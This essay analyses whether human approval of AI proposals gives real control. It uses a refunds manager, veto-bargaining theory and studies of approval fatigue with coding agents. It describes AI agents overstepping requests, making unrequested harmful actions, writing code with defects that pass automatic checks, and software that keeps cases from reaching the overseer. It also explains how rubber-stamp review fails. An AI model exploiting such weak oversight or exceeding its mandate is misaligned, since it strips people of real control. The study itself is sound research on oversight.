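Even a perfectly attentive manager who only stands by can keep decisions within limits but doesn't choose among the options inside them. A herder with a good horse can keep his cattle off the road, but he doesn't decide which patch of grass they eat. Similarly, Pettit's posts keep the ball near its line without controlling its speed.

In Pettit's model, the alarm rings when someone's prospects fall below a level they find acceptable, which he expects to vary from person to person. The manager has such a level too. Suppose she would accept either a full refund or a £15 replacement for a cracked £40 kettle, and that 200 customers a month would be happy with either. An AI that always proposes the refund costs the shop £5,000 a month more than one that always proposes the replacement. She might read every file carefully and approve all 200 proposals under either system.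 Her veto keeps these customers from getting £400, but whatever determined the AI's habits also determines whether the shop spends the extra £5,000.

How much this matters depends on how wide the limits are. If the refund policy leaves only one acceptable answer to each claim, a manager who reliably refuses all the others has in effect chosen that answer. If it leaves a dozen, she has ruled out the worst answers and the AI chooses among the rest. She could narrow the range by being stricter, but each time she refuses, she gets the fallback outcome instead of the proposal she would have liked. This gives some bargaining power to whoever writes the proposals.

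### The veto nobody expects

A British bill becomes law only when the monarch assents to it. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who rejected a bill to arm a militia in Scotland in March 1708. Parliament has never abolished the power. A lawyer who looked only at the formal rules would conclude that the king can veto any bill, and that monarchs have approved of every bill since 1708.

The British monarch can still legally refuse a bill, but few people think this gives the monarch control over legislation. By convention, the monarch assents to whatever the two Houses pass. Walter Bagehot wrote in *The English Constitution* (1867) that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if they sent it to her. The monarch might notice a bad bill and dislike it, but that dislike no longer leads to refusal, because everyone, including the monarch, expects the bill to be signed.

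Even the 1708 refusal is a poor example of royal control, because Queen Anne acted on the advice of her ministers, who feared that a French invasion force was heading for Scotland and that the militia might be disloyal. In 2019, some lawyers argued that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse a Brexit bill that Parliament was passing against the ministers' wishes. A refusal on that advice would have been the ministers' choice rather than hers. Others thought that this would break the convention, and the bill became law.

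Some people think a monarch could still properly refuse a monstrous bill, such as one that abolished elections. If so, the veto gives some standby control over such bills, but none over the ordinary ones that make up nearly all of Parliament's work.

The herder and the king both went a long time without stopping anything. They differ in what would have happened if there had been something to stop. The manager could become like the king without any change to her software if the shop's owner and the warehouse began to treat her approval as a formality.

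### When an unused veto is control

An unused veto gives the manager control over a particular kind of bad refund if all of the following are true:

- She has her own standard for which refunds are unacceptable, and doesn't simply take it from the proposal.
- If the AI proposed an unacceptable refund, something she could see in the time available would be different, and she would notice it.
- Having noticed, she would refuse, despite the queue, her bonus and what her colleagues expect.
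- Her refusal would stop the payment, and the fallback outcome would be better by her own standard than paying.

A manager can meet all these conditions without ever having refused anything. The father on the bench meets the equivalent conditions even on an afternoon when his daughter never goes near the pond. The king fails the third condition for ordinary bills, and a manager looking at a photograph with undetectable edits fails the second. Someone who refuses one in ten refunds at random will stop some frauds, but she fails the second and third conditions because her refusals don't depend on whether a claim is fraudulent.

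The conditions apply separately to each kind of mistake. The manager could have firm control over misplaced decimal points and none over doctored photographs, so there may be no single answer to whether she controls the shop's refunds. Even where she meets all four conditions, she can keep refunds within the limits she cares about, but she doesn't choose which acceptable refunds the shop pays.

They are also matters of degree, and they multiply. Suppose she notices eight of the month's ten harmful proposals, would refuse nine in ten of those she notices, and has a payment system that always obeys her. She would then stop about seven. If she noticed none, she would stop none, however willing she was to refuse and however well the system worked. And in a month when the AI proposes nothing harmful, a manager who reads every file leaves the same log as one who approves everything without reading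 it.

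## Does a record of almost no refusals mean that the person is checking?

Two hypothetical shops use the same AI to propose refunds. In one month, each shop's manager sees 1,000 proposals, ten of them harmful. The careful manager reads every file and refuses eight of the harmful proposals, along with five good ones by mistake. The careless manager reads nothing, but he thinks a perfect approval rate would look suspicious, so he refuses 13 proposals at random. Both managers approve 98.7% of the proposals.

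The careful manager stopped eight harmful proposals. The careless one stopped an average of 0.13, because he had only a 1.3% chance of refusing each harmful proposal. He would stop none in about 88% of months. Over a year, she would stop about 96 of the 120 harmful proposals, compared with one or two for him.

The approval rate hides this because it mixes the catch rate with the rate at which a person refuses good proposals by mistake:

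refusals = (harmful proposals × catch rate) + (good proposals × mistaken-refusal rate)

The careful manager's refusals come to 10 × 80% plus 990 × 0.5%, or about 13. The careless manager's come to 10 × 1.3% plus 990 × 1.3%, which is also 13. Someone who has only the log knows the total, but many combinations of the other numbers would produce it.

The log does put an upper limit on how many harmful proposals a manager has stopped. If she approves 99.7% of proposals and refuses three a month, she can't have stopped more than three harmful ones a month. If the shop knows from complaints and bank disputes that the AI makes about ten harmful proposals a month, she catches at most about 30% of them. An owner who doesn't know how many harmful proposals the AI makes can't work out even this maximum percentage.

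Rereading the refused files would help a little. Eight of the careful manager's 13 refused payments were harmful, and probably none of the careless manager's were, so an owner who compared them would soon spot the careless manager. But a manager who refuses one absurd £400 kettle refund and approves nine subtle frauds would pass this check. To find the harmful payments a manager missed, the owner has to reread the 987 approvals. In a random sample of 100 approvals from each manager, she would expect to find 0.2 harmful payments for the careful manager and one for the careless manager, which is too small a difference to judge either of them by.

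### The same puzzle in Congress

Political scientists faced this problem in the early 1980s. The US Congress rarely held hearings about regulatory agencies and reviewed their budgets and appointments only superficially, so many observers concluded that the agencies did as they liked. In a 1982 article, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran pointed out that hearings would also be rare if Congress had full control. Agencies that fear punishment do what Congress wants, so Congress seldom has to punish them.

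In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) therefore looked for evidence that would differ between the two cases. They tested whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, changed its work when the senators overseeing it changed their views. They measured those views by the scores that a liberal campaign group gave each senator. Between 1964 and 1976, the more the oversight subcommittee favoured consumer activism, the larger the share of cases the commission brought under a newer consumer law on lending.

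The political scientist Terry Moe objected that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work, according to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his reply. An illustration like this shows that control is possible without showing that anyone should expect it.

The argument is also a reason not to judge the refunds manager too quickly, but a weaker one than it was for Congress. Officials at the commission could foresee a hearing and change their plans to avoid it. An AI that proposes refunds won't make more cautious proposals because the manager might say no, unless someone has built it to learn from her refusals. If nobody has, her refusals are rare either because the proposals were mostly good or because she let bad ones through.

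### Planting bad proposals

The owner can find out whether the manager is checking by planting some proposals that she knows are bad. Suppose she has 20 made up, mixes them into the month's queue, and has the payment system block any that the manager approves. The careful manager should catch about 16, while the careless one, who refuses 1.3% of whatever he sees, will probably catch none. The careless manager would catch more than two only about once in 500 months, and the careful one would catch fewer than 11 only about once in 400. At a minute per proposal, the test takes 20 minutes of the manager's time.

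*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test for any AI agent that is supposed to depend on human approval. It suggests measuring whether reviewers notice proposals that are materially wrong but that the system intercepts before they take effect, as well as how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If approvals turn out to be a formality, the paper argues, the agent is working at a higher level of autonomy than the company's policy states.

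Twenty planted proposals are enough to distinguish a manager who catches nearly all of them from one who catches almost none, but not to measure anyone's catch rate precisely. If the careful manager catches 16, her true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones, because spotting 20 crude forgeries doesn't show that a manager can detect edited photographs.

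Planting bad proposals also makes bad proposals easier to catch, because people find things more easily when there are more of them. Adding 20 planted proposals to ten real bad ones raises the share of bad proposals in the queue from 1% to almost 3%. In laboratory searches, people miss fewer targets when known targets are mixed in and they are told afterwards whether they found them, but the improvement is mostly for the kind of target planted. A manager's test score may therefore overstate how well she normally checks, especially if she knows that the shop runs such tests.

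### The test with 1,053 people

A large test of this kind appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August to explain why the company's coding agent would stop asking users to approve most actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

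The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, the second AI model behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

These figures imply that the testers and the check both stopped 137 of the commands, and that neither stopped 110. Of the 116 commands the check missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands the check caught. So the testers did worse on the commands where their help would have been most useful, although six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

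People also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The refunds manager sees 50 proposals a day. If her catch rate were 13.6%, she would stop between one and two of the ten harmful refunds each month. At 5%, she would stop one every two months.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to her. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a disastrous command in someone else's test environment would not harm them. Some may have noticed the danger and reasonably not cared. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts before the command appeared may have been faster clickers to begin with.

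A catch rate also means little without the rate of mistaken refusals, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked in these sessions. The company was also measuring its own product, in an announcement that it was making that product the default. These problems don't make it likely that the testers were careful, since about six in seven approved the one clearly dangerous command they had to notice.

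The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe. He noted that the automated check still let 11% through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about how well the product resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

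### What real users approve

Anthropic also reported that its customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. The same people, using the same software, reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts.

These users may read plans and not prompts, but the refusal rates can't establish that. Most prompts ask about routine commands that should be approved, and a plan can fall short in many more ways than a command can. A user who rejects a plan can also say what she wants and get a better one, but if she rejects a command, the work may stop. The 39% does rule out the possibility that these users are too timid or too trusting to refuse an AI anything.

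Anthropic also has some evidence about harm. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Still, the harmful actions in the manual sessions occurred even though a person was there to refuse them.

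### Two independent experiments

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one version, 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

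That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's study. One explanation is that a bad action came up every two or three prompts, which gave people a reason to keep reading. The prompts also described each action in plain language, and the decisions took only about two and a half minutes in total.

The people who approved some of these actions may also have wanted them. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They blocked about 68% of the actions other than the airport call.

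Their vigilance also led them to refuse about 6% of the actions that the task required. If the refunds manager behaved the same way, she would stop six harmful refunds a month but wrongly refuse 58 good ones, which would anger many customers. Her approval rate would fall to about 94%.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, test it, change it or question the agent before handing it over. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning it failed a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks on the screen. Participants were warned in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

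| Study | What people checked | How common the bad items were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Yan | An assistant's everyday actions | Seven in 18 | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its automatic checks | Two in six, plus two with visible failures | 39% |

The three tasks are different, so comparing their results doesn't measure the effect of any one thing. But in all three, people could actually refuse or correct items, and a large share of the bad ones got past them. In the refunds example, one proposal in a hundred is bad, which is closer to Anthropic's conditions than to those of the other two.

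### Asking the person who checks

An owner who doesn't want to plant bad proposals might ask the manager whether she reads them, and some people answer such questions candidly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely.

Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve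 more freely, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, in a much smaller group, 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. For example, a manager who has approved 200 refunds for cracked kettles may not have decided that the shop should always pay for them.

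People who sincerely believe that they are checking can be wrong. When participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements tested, including one in which more than half of the unrequested actions went ahead. People judged their own thoroughness somewhat better. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually said they had checked more thoroughly when they caught it. But people who rated their checking highly were no more thorough than people who didn't.

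Activity logs are no better a guide to whether someone is checking. In the same study, people who found the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A shop that measured its manager's diligence by her clicks and keystrokes would tend to rate her lower when she checked more carefully.

### Why people stop checking

Several different things can lead someone to approve a bad proposal, and she needn't be lazy for any of them to happen.

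Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when they needed to act, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the same instruments. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong recommendations, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

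The comparison shows that a recommendation can make people worse at using evidence they already have, although the participants were students, not pilots, and it is often sensible to rely on an aid that is nearly always right. The refunds manager who used to notice a mismatched order number when she handled claims herself may miss it when the screen shows "Proposed: full refund".

Attention also fades when nothing goes wrong. In two of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, the agent's code visibly failed its checks, so participants knew it could make mistakes. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This result rests on only 18 people. Some tasks were also harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If this result holds up, a visible failure keeps people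 alert only briefly. The refunds manager sees about 99 good proposals for each harmful one.

Attention is limited as well as fragile. Each routine question uses up some of the attention that a dangerous action will need, so past a certain point, asking a person about more actions makes the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this by comparing an AI that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, which most people would call safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people asked for many approvals stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

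Even an alert person misses things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation, which is that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target and stop searching sooner. Some misses are slips that people make because they have got used to answering no, and they correct these slips if they get the chance.

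In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Harmful refunds make up 1% of the shop's proposals, which seems to put them at the easier end of that range, but some kinds may be much rarer. If the ten harmful refunds in 1,000 proposals include one edited photograph, one empty parcel and one customer using a stolen account, the manager sees each of these only once. She might reliably catch the most common fraud and hardly ever catch the others. Checking refund files is different from scanning pictures, though, and an order number that doesn't match may be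 easier to spot than a knife behind a hairdryer.

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they see it, as when computer users learn to dismiss security warnings. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among people who review code written by AI agents for public software projects. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the code in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review at the start to 0.79 at the end. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

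Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the AI would have approved more without inspecting less. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and several of these AI agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly and can't rule out that it improved. So even in a study of 400 people, fewer comments, like a higher approval rate, could mean either that reviewers checked less or that the code got better.

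Some approvals go unchecked because the person has no way to check them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, counts 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script whose contents the user can't see, however long she studies the prompt.

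### Clerks, doctors and the clock

This problem predates AI agents. In 2014, Poland's job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. The foundation attributed this partly to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government scrapped the system in 2019.

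Like the manager's approval rate, the 0.58% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the computer was wrong. If it had been wrong about 5% of people, the clerks could have corrected at most 12% of its errors, but if it had been wrong about 0.5%, they could have corrected all of them. We can't tell from the 0.58% alone which case is closer to the truth, but the reasons Panoptykon gives make the first far more believable.

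In 2023, ProPublica reported that a computer system at the American health insurer Cigna compared claims for certain tests and treatments with the patients' diagnoses and flagged mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine procedures.

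The 1.2 seconds per claim is better evidence of whether the doctors were checking than any approval rate, because it doesn't depend on how many of the refusals were wrong. Nobody can read a medical file in that time. If the system was good enough, the doctors might have been right to sign every refusal, but they didn't judge the claims themselves. At the same speed, the refunds manager would get through her month's 1,000 proposals in 20 minutes.

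A very short review time is evidence that a person isn't checking, but a long one doesn't show that they are. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study took 10.8 minutes on average when they found a silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it, so people who check do tend to take longer. But the code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed went from a median response time of 3.9 hours early on to 13.5 hours in the later period, while commenting less. Most of that time was probably spent with the code waiting in a queue. Similarly, if a manager opens a refund request, answers the phone and approves the refund ten minutes later, the log can make the approval look like a careful review.

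### When people do refuse

People do not always approve what a computer suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared the staff's decisions on the affected calls with their decisions on the others.

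Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. This was true even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. So whether they overrode the system depended at least partly on whether it had made a mistake. An owner would want to know whether a manager's refusals depend on mistakes in the same way.

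The hotline staff had advantages that the refunds manager may lack. They had heard or read what the caller said and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own view of the risk. They were already making a serious decision, and the score gave them one more piece of information. The manager has a minute to review a proposal about a £40 kettle, using a file put together by the same AI that made the proposal.

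A larger experiment had a more discouraging result. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the experiment in its TechDispatch 2/2025.

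They sometimes overrode each system, but some of their reasons were their own biases or their idea of what the company wanted. A log of their decisions would have shown people exercising independent judgement, but their refusals did no more to reduce discrimination than the careless manager's 13.

The difference from the hotline may arise partly because errors there were easier to see in a single case. A risk score that is far too low for a frightening phone call looks wrong by itself, but a recommendation to reject one job applicant usually doesn't. Discrimination shows up in how a system treats many applicants, and each overseer was looking at them one at a time. If the shop's AI turned down good claims from customers with foreign surnames slightly more often than others, the manager could read every file carefully and never find a decision she had a reason to refuse.

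## How much does the person decide when the AI writes the proposals?

Even a manager who reads every file and refuses whenever refusing would help can end up paying refunds she thinks are too high, because she can choose only between the AI's proposal and the fallback outcome. Political scientists have a simple model of how much worse this restriction makes the outcome for her.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local public spending. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents can only vote for or against it. If the budget fails, the law sets a fallback, such as last year's spending or none. Romer and Rosenthal showed that officials can spend more than the voter in the middle wants, because voters have no rival proposal to choose. Economists had often assumed that spending would settle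 at the level that voter wanted.

### One refund, worked through

Suppose a customer buys a £100 set of pans and one arrives dented. The manager thinks a £40 refund is right, and she minds overpaying as much as underpaying by the same amount. The AI tends towards £90. If she refuses its proposal, the customer gets only a £10 voucher.

She accepts any refund *x* that is no further from her ideal, *m*, than the fallback, *q*, is:

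|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

The voucher is £30 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything from £10 to £70. If the AI proposes the amount nearest £90 that she will approve, it proposes £70. She says yes. (At exactly £70 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she approves. A penny less would settle it.)

Without her veto, the shop would have paid £90, so the veto saves £20 although she never uses it. But she is no better off than if she had refused, because £70 and £10 are equally far from the £40 she prefers. She decides whether the customer gets £70 or £10, and she would have refused £71, but the AI chooses among the 61 whole-pound amounts she would accept.

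In this model, a proposer who knows what the other side will accept never makes a proposal that gets vetoed. As Cameron and McCarty (2004) point out in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, rare vetoes, like rare congressional hearings, are therefore not a sign of weakness. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* finds that keeping a veto is better than handing over the decision if the veto leads the other party to drop enough poor projects it would otherwise have carried out.

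### What a refusal leads to

The shop can change the result without touching the AI or the manager, by changing what follows a refusal.

| Refund after a refusal | What she accepts | Result | Distance from her £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 to £80 | £80 | £40 |
| £10 | £10 to £70 | £70 | £30 |
| £25 | £25 to £55 | £55 | £15 |
| £40 | Only £40 | £40 | £0 |
| £55 | £25 to £55 | £55 | £15 |

In the last row, no proposal she would accept is better than the fallback by the AI's standard, so the fallback stands.

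Her loss is always the gap between her ideal and either the AI's tendency or the fallback, whichever is closer. With a £10 voucher, these gaps are £50 and £30, so she loses £30. The veto helps her only when the fallback is closer to her ideal than the AI's tendency is.

An owner who wants to be strict about refunds might decide that the customer gets nothing if the manager refuses. The first row shows that this raises the refund to £80, because the manager will now approve more rather than leave the customer with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about bills in Congress that would have cut federal programmes' budgets to zero every few years unless legislators renewed them. If legislators couldn't bear to let a programme lapse, the agency running it could ask for more. They also found that most voters may be better off when officials can raise some tax without a vote. The shop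 could similarly pay £40 automatically and ask the manager only about anything above that.

The numbers depend on how she weighs the two kinds of mistake. If she minds underpaying a customer twice as much as overpaying one, a £10 voucher is as bad for her as a £100 refund, so she accepts the AI's £90 proposal and her veto makes no difference. If she instead minds overpaying twice as much as underpaying, she accepts at most £55.

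The veto is also better at holding refunds down than at pushing them up. Suppose the AI tends towards £20. The manager would rather pay £40, but £20 is better than the £10 that would result from a veto, so she approves what the AI would have paid without her. Cameron and McCarty describe a similar finding from a study of US budgets by Kiewiet and McCubbins, in which the veto gave the president strong power when he wanted to cut spending and much less when he wanted to increase it.

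### The right to change the amount

If the manager can edit the proposal, she enters £40, and neither the fallback nor the AI's tendency matters any more. On this order, being able to edit is worth another £30 to her, more than the veto was.

People who can only refuse can block a plan that hurts them without necessarily getting the better one they asked for, as an experiment with language models illustrates. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One of them chose a single plan from a list of four, and all three had to vote yes or everyone would get a fallback payoff. In each of 60 games, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan first asked for another that would benefit everyone. Two copies of the proposer then each made an offer. Of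 the 120 offers, that representative vetoed the 83 that would have reduced its group's points, which left everyone with the fallback payoff.

In one game, a group's representative asked for a plan that would have given the group 58 points. The other two groups would also have gained from it. The proposer instead offered a plan worth 33 points to the representative's group. A veto blocked that plan and left the group with the 42 points it got from the fallback. Only the proposer could have put the 58-point plan to a vote.

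The result also counts against the assumption that a proposer can foresee a refusal. Without help, the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone in 6 of 60 games, while random choices would have done so in about 30. When it could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. These were invented games with displayed payoffs and one final offer, so a shop's AI that had seen thousands of approvals might predict the manager much better. In the case of the pans, better prediction would make no difference to her, though without it her refusals would show up in the log. If the AI proposes £90 and she refuses, the customer gets £10, which she dislikes exactly as much as £70.

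There is a case against letting the manager edit the AI's proposals. In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2004) considers a proposer who knows more than the person with the veto. Suppose the right refund could be anything from £0 to £100, only the AI has assessed the damage, and it always adds £20. If the manager rejects a proposal, the customer gets a fallback refund, which the shop has set at £80. When the AI proposes £60, she can work out that £40 would be right, but she approves because £80 would be worse. If she could edit, she would subtract the £20. A human clerk who expected this would start to distort his reports, so she would know less about the damage and make worse decisions. Mylovanov shows that too much freedom to overrule can leave both sides worse off, and that under certain conditions a veto with a well-chosen fallback can do as well as any other arrangement.

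That argument holds only if the proposer reacts to being overruled. If an AI adds £20 whatever she does, she has no reason to hold back and should edit every time. But if the developer retrains the AI on which proposals go through unedited, Mylovanov's worry applies again.

### When the AI can't tell what she will refuse

US presidents do veto bills, which the basic model predicts should never happen. Models in which Congress is unsure what the president will accept can explain these vetoes, and Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) uses them to study how presidents win concessions from a hostile Congress.

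Suppose the AI doesn't know whether the manager is lenient or strict. A lenient manager would ideally pay £40 and accepts up to £70. A strict one would ideally pay £25 and accepts up to £40. The AI can propose £40, which either would approve, or £70, which a strict manager would reject, leaving the £10 voucher. If *p* is the chance that the manager is strict, proposing £70 leads to an average refund of 10*p* + 70(1 − *p*), which is more than £40 only if *p* is below one half.

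So a lenient manager gets the £40 she wants if the AI takes her for a strict one. This gives her a reason to refuse some refunds she would rather pay. Refusing a £65 refund leaves her only £5 worse off than approving it, since the £10 that results from refusing is £30 from her ideal and £65 is £25 from it. If that brought later proposals down from £70 to £40, she would gain £30 on each. Presidents have a similar motive to veto a bill they mildly like in order to get a better one. According to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a set of notes on the book, Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. That figure excludes vetoed bills that Congress did not pass again. The manager's tactic works only if her refusals affect what the AI proposes next.

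A president can also threaten a veto before the bill is written. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that presidents had done so routinely for thirty years while vetoes fell sharply. Such threats are only partly believable, because a president can gain by threatening to veto a bill he would accept. The manager may be in a better position because she can write "never propose more than £40 for a single dented pan" into the AI's instructions. If the AI follows them, nobody has to guess whether she is bluffing. She has in effect written part of the proposal herself, though only for the cases she thought of beforehand.

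Uncertainty can also lead a proposer to offer a choice. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, find that when refusal is a serious risk, the proposer may do best to let the other side choose anything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal. The manager could then pick any refund from £10 to £90, and would pick £40. They also find that the other side gets less choice when the proposer expects agreement. A designer who applied this logic to the refund screen would conclude that a manager who approves 99% of proposals needs only one option.

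### Being asked again

If she refuses a proposal, the shop's system might send the request back to the AI for another try. The second proposal need not be better for her if the AI already has accurate information about what she will accept. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that, in this case, repeated offers lead to the same result as a single one. If she refuses £70, the AI proposes £70 again, and she gains nothing by waiting.

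When the proposer is unsure what the person with the veto wants, repeated proposals can help either side. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) describes one pattern in which the proposer starts high and quickly comes down, so the person with the veto gets close to her ideal unless it is extreme. In another pattern, called leapfrogging, the proposer starts low.

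Suppose the AI in the pans example thinks there is a 90% chance that the manager's ideal is £60 and a 10% chance that it is £45. To leapfrog, it first proposes slightly less than £30. A £45 manager accepts, since that beats a £10 voucher. A £60 manager refuses and waits for a higher proposal. Her refusal shows the AI that her ideal is £60, and therefore how much she will approve, so it proposes £90 from then on. She accepts because £90 is £30 from her ideal, while the voucher is £50 from it.

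Even if refund software doesn't plan this far ahead, a shop that sends claims back to the AI after the manager rejects its first proposals should check whether the second proposals are closer to what she wanted or only to what she will tolerate.

### What the manager never gets asked

The manager can't edit the refund on a claim that the software never sends her. Suppose the software's target is £20, and any claim it doesn't raise closes with the £10 voucher. If it raises the dented pan, the manager will change the refund to £40, which is £20 from the target. If it doesn't, the result is only £10 from the target. Software that keeps refunds as close as it can to £20 will therefore close the claim without raising it, and the manager won't be able to use her powers over it, however broad they are.

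Some selection is deliberate and sensible, since people don't want a prompt for everything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with rules that block dangerous actions, approve low-risk ones automatically and send the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Whoever writes those rules, or builds the classifier that applies them, decides which actions the manager can veto. If the classifier treats each £19 refund as low-risk, she may never see that the same customer has had thirty of them.

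The software also determines what kind of question the manager is asked. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The pans example also treats the claim as a choice of one number between £0 and £100, as the manager's screen would. If this is the ninth dented set from one supplier, the useful decision is whether to keep selling them, and choosing an amount won't prompt her to consider that.

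### Does the AI need aims of its own?

Romer and Rosenthal's model can apply to refund software even though the software doesn't want anything. The model requires only that the proposer have a steady tendency that differs from the manager's. Their typical proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the district needs more schooling than its voters would choose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a compatible point about current agents, most of which arguably have no hidden agenda but can still behave in ways their users wouldn't want.

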